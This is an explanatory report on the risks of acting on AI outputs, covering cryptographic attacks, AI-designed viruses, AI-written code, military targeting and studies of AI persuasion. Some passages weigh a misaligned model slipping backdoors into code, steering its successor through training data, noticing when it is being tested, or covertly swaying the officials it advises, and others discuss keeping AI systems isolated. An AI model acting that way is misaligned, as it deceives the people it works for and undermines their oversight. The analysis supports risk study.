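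None of these clinical studies tested an adviser of that kind. The researchers in Pakistan inserted the errors, and the dermatology system made its mistakes by accident. The doctors also had no reason to suspect sabotage, as the gatekeeper of an isolated system would. Suspicion might help, but it would also lead them to reject good advice, which doctors already do often enough to lose much of its value. The dermatologists gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the system contradicted it by mistake. The share could be much higher with a system that was trying to change their minds, but no clinical trial has measured it.

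## What happens when people build what AI systems design or discover

The main risk to the doctors and patients in these studies was wrong advice, but people who ask an AI system for a discovery or a design also face risks from correct answers.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The clearest example became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies, working separately, had found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so engineers can't remove them by fixing a program. They have to switch to encryption that relies on different mathematics.

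The US standards agency NIST has already published replacement "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Both now plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

They told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public and consulted it on what to disclose. They have not named any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. New safeguards are meant to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

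The models were in internal use, which is a mild form of isolation. Stricter isolation would have made little difference, because an attack on encryption is a piece of mathematics, which people can read on the screen of an air-gapped computer.

Governments both reassured people and urged them to act quickly. On 2 December, three American agencies, ONCD, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, stated that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). An executive order from June had given agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. NIST (2026) said it was confident in the new standards and called on all organisations to move faster. *Tech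 Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advised urgent action. Its chief technology officer told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

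The two messages are compatible because cryptographers call an algorithm broken long before anyone can use an attack to read encrypted data. An attack that needs a thousandth of the expected work counts as a break even if it would still take centuries. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement two days later confirmed that weaknesses exist but gave no reason to think anyone can easily exploit them today.

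The urgency comes from messages that people have already sent. The NSA advisory, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. Some data will be exposed if:

X + Y > Z

X is how long the data must stay secret, Y is how long the switch to new encryption will take, and Z is how long it will be before attackers can break the old encryption. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the switch takes four years, and a practical attack is ten years away. Records that the hospital sends just before it completes the switch stay sensitive until year 24, but an attacker who copied them can read them from year ten. If the hospital switches in one year instead of four,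 it sends far fewer records under the old encryption, but it still can't protect the ones that attackers have already copied.

### Why withholding a model doesn't undo its discovery

Keeping a model unreleased stops customers from asking it for the attack. But the researchers who saw the attack still know it, and others can still find the same weakness. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. She supports caution about publishing an attack but opposes slowing the research that finds it. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

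Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her view. The evidence would be stronger if they had found the same weakness, but they haven't revealed whether they did. Both have unusually capable models and large budgets, so a group without either might take much longer. Withholding the models could therefore still provide useful time.

Announcing a discovery shortens that time, because other people learn that there is something to find. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses that followed the American announcements. One cryptography engineer looked at which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the secret might be an attack, possible on ordinary computers, against a widely used family of codes. A well-known security expert reported hearing something similar from a source. Nobody who can speak openly about the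 findings has confirmed either account, and the NSA guidance doesn't describe those algorithms as broken.

AI models can help with this kind of guessing. In November a cryptographer who had been briefed on a different, then unpublished Anthropic result posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can easily turn back into it, so the cryptographer could later prove that he had known the title. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that an outsider used two AI models to try plausible titles until one produced the right code. The outsider recovered only a title, and an attack would be far harder to reconstruct, but the title described the result closely enough for Aaronson to explain what it meant.

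Secrecy also leaves defenders unable to tell which of their systems to fix first. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the switch and take down important services. Naming the algorithms would help defenders set priorities, but it would also help attackers.

That conflict arises only when people already depend on the system found to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described two attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication did little harm and let other cryptographers check the work.

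### From a genome on a screen to a virus

A genome sequence on a computer can't infect anything until somebody synthesizes it. That step gives people one more chance to intervene than they have with a mathematical attack, which is ready to use once somebody writes it as a program.

In September 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. They chose a small, well-studied virus that infects only bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tried, 16 produced working viruses, and a mixture of these overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

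This is the closest real case to Alice's bacterium, because the researchers could see whether a design worked but couldn't predict which ones would. About 18 designs failed for each one that worked, which is tolerable when tests are cheap and done in a dish. The result doesn't show that AI can design a virus that harms people. Viruses that infect humans are mostly larger and have to get past an immune system. The developers of the underlying models had also left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the main training data.

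Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from specialised companies, many of which screen each order before filling it. Software compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff look into matches and check who the customer is. Screening doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the sequence, or whether that system was isolated, so it still works if a gatekeeper has made a mistake or is the one placing the order.

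Screening programs look for resemblance to known harmful proteins, so they can miss a protein that does the same job with a different sequence. In a Microsoft-led study published in Science, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening would catch AI-designed versions of harmful proteins. They used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening programs. The programs were good at recognising the natural proteins but missed many of the variants.

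The researchers told governments and the makers of the screening programs before publishing, and worked with the makers on a fix. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to still work. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3 percent would have been harmful, or even functional. An independent organisation now decides who may see the most sensitive data.

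This repair was much easier than the one cryptography needs. A DNA company is better protected from the next order after it updates its screening program, whereas encryption has to be changed in every one of the many devices that use it. But the repair covers only variants of proteins already known to be dangerous. If a harmful design had no known relative, the software would have nothing to match it to. Some suppliers also don't screen orders, and many countries don't require them to, so a buyer refused by one company may be able to go to another.

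### What novices could do with AI help

Somebody who has the DNA also needs laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this skill AI can supply. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual biological safety filters switched off.

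Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference is not significant, but with only nine successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. People with AI got further through most of the individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI.

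Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI found the AI less helpful as the weeks passed. That fits the idea that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a similar gap among professional scientists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that on computer-based biology tasks, which depend less on manual skill, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent.

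A later analysis makes the laboratory result less reassuring. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Newer models gave more accurate answers, so some of the barrier in 2025 was model quality, and that part is shrinking. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with late-2026 models, so Hong and colleagues' finding is best read as a measurement of one generation of chatbots.

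It also concerns only novices. A trained virologist wouldn't need help growing cells, and might get much more out of a good design than a student would. A virologist is also more likely to work somewhere with colleagues, safety officers and an account at a DNA company that screens orders.

### Code that nobody wrote by hand

People use AI designs more often in software, which needs no laboratory, than in any other field. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in Science, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of the new functions in the Python language that American contributors submitted at the end of 2024. That figure is already old, and models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

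Before a change becomes part of a well-run software project, automated tests run on it and another programmer reads it. Watanabe and colleagues (2025) followed 567 changes that open-source programmers proposed with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Project maintainers accepted 84 percent of them, compared with 91 percent of similar changes written by people. They left a little over half of the accepted Claude Code changes unaltered.

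Code that people accept can still have defects, and studies that look for defects directly are less reassuring. In a 2025 study, He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. After adoption, the projects produced code faster, but only for the first couple of months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 30 percent, and the code became about 40 percent more complex. Many such warnings are harmless, and some of the increase came from having more code.

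Security flaws matter more. Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 200 programming tasks from real projects. The best-performing agent, which used a Claude model from mid-2025, produced working code for 61 percent of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 10.5 percent. About five out of six working solutions therefore had a security flaw. The tasks were unusually hard to do securely, because the researchers picked ones on which human programmers had previously introduced a flaw. The study is good evidence that working code can be insecure, but it doesn't show how often AI-written code in general is insecure, or whether people would have done better.

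A comparison of more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code suggests that AI systems and human programmers make different mistakes (Cotroneo and colleagues, 2025). The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human code was more complicated and harder to maintain. Newer models have probably improved on all of these results.

Even if AI code becomes as good as human code line for line, reviewers may struggle with the quantity. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review and its programmers propose 80 changes a week. Reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each change. If AI lets the programmers propose 320 changes, reviewers have seven and a half minutes for each. Many teams have another AI model do the first reading, but a model may overlook flaws introduced by another model from the same family.

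Review is least reliable when someone is deliberately trying to get a flaw through. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logging in to a test computer took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A contributor had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project before adding it. The backdoor had already reached test versions of several systems, and the engineer caught it largely by luck. A misaligned model that writes code for thousands of projects would have done as much useful work as that contributor, and it would have far more opportunities to add a backdoor.

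### The developer as user

A developer is usually the first to use its own model, often to build the next one. Models write training software, choose and write training data, and grade other models' answers. An isolated model can therefore influence its successor without any connection to it, because the developer's staff transfer the files. The successor might not be isolated, and if the developer releases it, the isolated model's influence could reach the public.

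The older model is handling a growing amount of work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training. Those using a newer Claude model took about 4.4 hours to match what those using an older one achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one small task, but developers have an obvious reason to use a model that makes them 1.8 times faster, and people who work that fast have less time to read what the model wrote.

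A model can shape another model more directly through training data than through code. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large model R1. As intended, the smaller models picked up much of R1's ability to reason through problems. A model can also pass on traits that nobody intended. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named owls as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

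No reviewer could have detected the preference for owls by reading the numbers. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that training data can pass screening for harmful content and still make a model misaligned.

A developer could partly remedy this by having an unrelated model write the data, since the owl effect disappeared when the two models had started from different underlying models. Programmers have a similar defence for compilers, the programs that turn readable code into code a machine can run. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to other programs and to every new version of itself, although its own readable code looks clean. An engineer can expose it by also building the new version with an independent compiler and comparing the results. The comparison is much less exact for AI models, since two training runs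 never give identical models, and an unrelated model could have faults of its own.

No one has shown that a model in real use has deliberately shaped its successor. The model would have to predict how particular training examples affect the successor, and it would rarely get feedback on whether an attempt had worked. Accidental inheritance seems more likely for now. If a model that has learned to flatter its users grades its successor's answers, it may well reward flattery. Human graders do this too, but their errors vary from person to person, while a single model can repeat the same error across millions of answers.

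### Testing before use, and undoing harm afterwards

These cases differ in whether people can test the output before they use it, and in what they can still do if it causes harm:

| Output | Test before use | If it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on encryption | Often easy, by running it on a weakened version | People can replace the encryption but not protect messages already copied |
| Virus genome | Only by making the virus | Almost nothing can recall a virus that spreads between people |
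| Program | Cheap tests find common faults but seldom hidden ones | An update usually repairs the program, though not a theft of data |
| Successor model | Possible, but the model may recognise the test | The developer can withdraw and retrain it, unless others have copies |

Some cryptographic attacks are very easy to test. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm it. Attacks that only make codebreaking somewhat faster are harder to confirm and may need an expert or a machine-checked proof.

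Testing a program or a new model can tell the developer whether to go ahead, and if the test misses a problem, there is usually a chance to fix it later. But a successful test of an attack or a dangerous virus confirms that it can do damage, so the useful checks concern who can get it and what they would need to use it. DNA screening is one such check, and so is the companies' decision to restrict access to their findings.

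Software is probably where AI outputs cause the most harm today, because people use so much of it, but most of that harm is small and repairable. A developer can use those failures to improve its reviews, but because it can't learn about pandemics that way, it has to decide beforehand whether to ask the system for a design that could spread by itself.

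## What happens when governments and armed forces act on AI advice

Intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories run some of the most strictly isolated AI models in use. They keep these models off the internet mainly to protect secrets. Many of the people who read the models' answers have the authority to act on them, and the isolation does not restrict how they use that authority.

### Models on classified networks

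In May 2024 Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a model based on GPT-4 that ran on a cloud with no connection to the internet. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to a Microsoft executive, no major language model had operated that way before. The agencies wanted help with the growing amount of classified information they produce, but they worried about leaks and hacking. The model could read files without learning from them, so one analyst's secret question couldn't turn up in another's answer. In theory, about 10,000 people could use it.

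The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, followed in 2025. It moved its supercomputer Venado to a classified network early that year and announced in August that Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at other nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. According to ExecutiveGov, their work includes studying how plutonium ages. Suppose o3 helped them conclude that the plutonium in old warheads would last another thirty years. The government might then keep the warheads, and the air gap would not affect whether the conclusion was right.

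The Pentagon now uses commercial models far more widely and on networks with different levels of security. In July 2025 it picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to work on national security tasks (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A year later it opened ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers through a platform called GenAI.mil (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The military version of ChatGPT is approved only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), and classified systems get their models separately.

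In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), two officials describe how they use GenAI.mil. One has told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Staff can still reject the model's suggestions, but a junior analyst who does so may have to explain why. The other official can't build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox, and gets as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Restrictions that slow people down that much will be hard to keep in place.

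The secrecy that an air gap protects also makes mistakes harder to catch, because only people with a security clearance can see the AI's answers, and they can't ask outside experts to check them.

### Target selection in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on a single map. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven had also included Claude since late 2024. For example, commanders could ask for a list of missile batteries ranked by importance, and Maven could propose which unit should attack each one and with what weapons. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

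Militaries had used AI to find targets for years, but the scale and pace of its use in Iran seem new, as RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out. Maven takes in live data and lets commanders go from finding a target to ordering an attack in the same program, so it isn't an isolated system. But the language model inside it works much like an oracle. It recommends what to hit and with which weapon, and a person makes the final decision, according to GZERO Media. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, also said that commanders keep the final decision (Ground News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*).

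It's unclear how much time people had to review each target. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once. Fifty officers working twelve hours each could have spent 36 minutes on every target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The military hasn't said how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took, so the pace alone doesn't show that approval was a formality.

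In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. They said they mainly checked that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

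Speed also matters because it increases the number of decisions. By the White House's count, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. At a hypothetical error rate of even one wrong approval in a thousand, reviewers would have approved at least 13 wrong strikes.

### The school in Minab

One strike on the first day of the war hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence still listed the site as military.

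In September, American media reported the Pentagon investigators' findings, and the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) summarised them. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

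If this account is right, those staff assumed the intelligence was sound because Maven had raised no warning, but the company says Maven was never meant to check that. Maven could hardly have flagged a note it had no access to, and an isolated system would have the same limitation. More time would have helped the reviewers only if they had used it to look outside the target file, for example at a recent satellite image.

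Much about the strike remains unconfirmed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on human error. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. As of October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, which left the role of AI unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

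These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Maven may have recommended the school because people had labelled it a military site years earlier, and a person may then have approved the target for the same reason. A paper map with the same label could have led to the same strike, though staff using paper maps would presumably have attacked fewer targets that day and might have checked each one more closely.

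Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could work well if the system gets recent images and the records that Maven lacked. But staff may also be reassured when this second system flags no problem, even if it has missed one.

### Replacing a model that people rely on

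The war also tested an older prediction, that people might come to rely on a confined system so heavily that nobody would be willing to change it. Hours before the first strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. The military used Claude in the strikes anyway. It was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months, as Olson (2026) wrote in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

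By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, and Maven had switched months earlier. The prediction was too pessimistic about replacing one company's model. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with similar models, and its technology chief told reporters that the mistake had been to depend on only one model. Nothing suggests the Pentagon considered going back to choosing targets without such models.

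The ban Anthropic wanted on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike on Minab if a person approved it. Such a ban requires a person to be involved in the decision, but it does not ensure that the person checks satellite imagery first.

### Experiments on security decisions

Few experiments test how people use AI advice on matters of war. The most recent, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), had participants discuss defence spending with a chatbot that argued from a particular set of values without telling them. When the chatbot argued for higher spending on grounds of economic stability and national strength, participants shifted towards that view. Most participants treated the chatbot as a neutral aide. People with strong views tended to resist it, and some shifted away from its position.

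Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested something closer to a targeting decision. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial photographs, each marked as showing either enemies or civilians. They then saw one photograph again without its mark and had to remember which group it showed. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's responses were random, but participants changed their minds in most cases when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

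The participants were mostly students working from a fleeting memory, and they could not look again, whereas an officer with a target file usually can. The experiment is a better guide to how people behave when they must decide quickly with nothing to check than to how trained officers behave when they have time.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) suggests that people's knowledge of AI affects how much they rely on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. The Pentagon has just given 3 million people access to AI. If these results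 hold for soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them more likely to over-rely on it.

### Contracts, rules and reports

Civilian officials make less dramatic decisions with AI, and outsiders can more often see what went wrong.

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs used an AI program to identify contracts it might cancel. An engineer from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, had written the program in a hurry. ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings that June. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out most of it. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them by the time ProPublica published. The engineer said that staff had vetted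 the list, but also that nobody should run his code and simply do what it recommended.

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises people who miss welfare obligations. In August 2025, a month after the report came out, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist and quoted words from a court judgment that weren't in it. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, corrected the report in October and returned part of the fee. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations were unaffected.

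In 2024, Alaska's education commissioner used AI to draft a policy on mobile phones in schools. Before the state board met, she noticed that some of the sources were wrong and sent out corrections. That October, the Alaska Beacon, a news site, found that the document still cited studies that didn't exist.

Someone without expertise could have found these errors by looking up a reference or comparing a contract's stated value with its real one. The people who relied on the output either didn't check or didn't finish checking, and outsiders found the remaining errors because they could get the documents. Rudge could not have read a report stored on a classified network. The note about Minab stayed in a disconnected system for seven years, where hardly anybody could have found it.

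Britain offers a better example. When the Scottish government asked the public how it should regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, more than 2,000 people replied. Officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort the answers into themes, and also sorted them themselves. The British government reported in May 2025 that the results were nearly identical. Officials could check the tool's summary against every answer. Mistakes would also have done less harm than in the case of hospital contracts, where a single misreading could end a hospital's supply of equipment, because one misfiled answer would have changed a total only slightly.

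### How far text alone can persuade

In all of these cases, the AI system made mistakes or repeated other people's. A misaligned AI adviser might try to change an official's mind on purpose, though an isolated one could do so only through text.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially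 opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

AI also changed what people did with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. (In the earlier study with a £97 prize, talking to a chatbot didn't change how much people gave. A pound is easier to part with, and Claude had instructions to raise money.)

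The AI seems to be more persuasive than the debaters because it provides more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had trained against it. The developer of an isolated system could set the same limits, as designers of low-bandwidth oracles do. The system would then be as persuasive as a champion debater. That is safer than a more persuasive system, but it would still give a system nobody fully trusts a lot of influence over the official it advises.

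Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what it told them was false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, similarly found that models could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced the harm, though this depends on the model following the instruction. Later corrections reversed the harm, but somebody has to know that a correction is needed.

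Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in more natural conditions. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people to have them.

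Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the strong persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world at all. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, where a campaign has to reach millions of uninterested people, but less so about models that advise officials. An official who asks a model whether to sanction a foreign bank has raised the subject and wants to hear the arguments, so the openly persuasive conversation is probably the closer comparison, even if the official doesn't know that the model has taken a side.

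Hidden persuasion can work on people who have come to a system for advice on the same choice it is steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book from a real catalogue with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books, 61 percent chose one, far more than when those books were only displayed prominently. The persuasion still worked when participants were warned and the books were labelled "Sponsored". Choosing a book matters much less than imposing sanctions, though, and an official would have colleagues to ask.

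The effects on opinion also fade. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, usually about ten months later. This helps only if people have time to reconsider before they act, which they don't if an official signs an order the same afternoon.

Officials can better resist an AI's persuasion if they argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to a language model, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and so it persuaded them more. Officials could learn to raise objections anyway, to protect their own judgment.

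Warning people about AI persuasion has had mixed results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning gave some protection in two studies with 3,208 people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a more specific warning, a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues, while a simple label had little effect. An agency could show its officials the same kind of card, but it would not reveal a misaligned system's real aim, because that aim would not be in the system's instructions.

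## Whether developers keep their systems isolated

Governments isolate the models on their classified networks mainly to protect secrets. Most other people use models that can search the internet, and a growing number use models that can also act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect developers to reverse this, and say on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that developers "won't" keep an AI in a box.

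Their reason is commercial. An AI that can read a customer's email and use the web earns more than one that can't, and a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose out to a more reckless one. Much of this had already happened when they wrote, so their prediction partly describes what developers were already doing. The events of 2026 are a better test of it, because developers then had strong reasons to disconnect their models.

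A model can end up online because its developer connects it deliberately, because somebody makes a mistake, or because the model escapes. Deliberate connections are the best evidence of whether developers want isolation, while mistakes and escapes show how well they maintain it when they do want it.

### Connections by choice

Most proposals for isolating an AI system start by keeping it off the internet. In an April 2023 Time essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist and AI-risk campaigner Max Tegmark listed things not to do with a powerful AI, including teaching it to write code and connecting it to the internet. He presented the list as conventional wisdom and complained that the industry had broken every rule on it.

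OpenAI had connected a model to the web by 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web before answering a question. The researchers hoped this would make its answers more accurate, and they had it quote its sources so that people could check the answers more easily. The model could send search queries, follow links and quote pages, but it couldn't fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this. They thought the risk from such a weak model was very low, but wrote that developers should need stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training.

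WebGPT used the live web during training, so Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to write that AIs don't get internet access while training. The practice continued into 2026, when OpenAI decided to end it for its most advanced models. The error means developers had been less cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares thought, so it doesn't weaken their prediction.

ChatGPT couldn't search the web when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Four months later OpenAI announced plugins, which let it look things up, run programs and use other companies' services. OpenAI explained that a language model's training data goes out of date, and that a model by itself can only produce text. OpenAI was offering to remove the second limitation, which is the defining feature of an oracle.

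OpenAI took several precautions with ChatGPT's plugins, which it first gave to a small group of users. Its own web browsing plugin could read pages but not submit forms, and the plugin that ran programs had no internet access. Other companies' plugins could do more, such as filling a shopping basket or sending messages. In July 2023 OpenAI switched off browsing for nearly three months because ChatGPT sometimes reproduced the full text of web pages, and OpenAI wanted to respect the owners' rights. So it was willing to disconnect a popular product, at least over a copyright problem.

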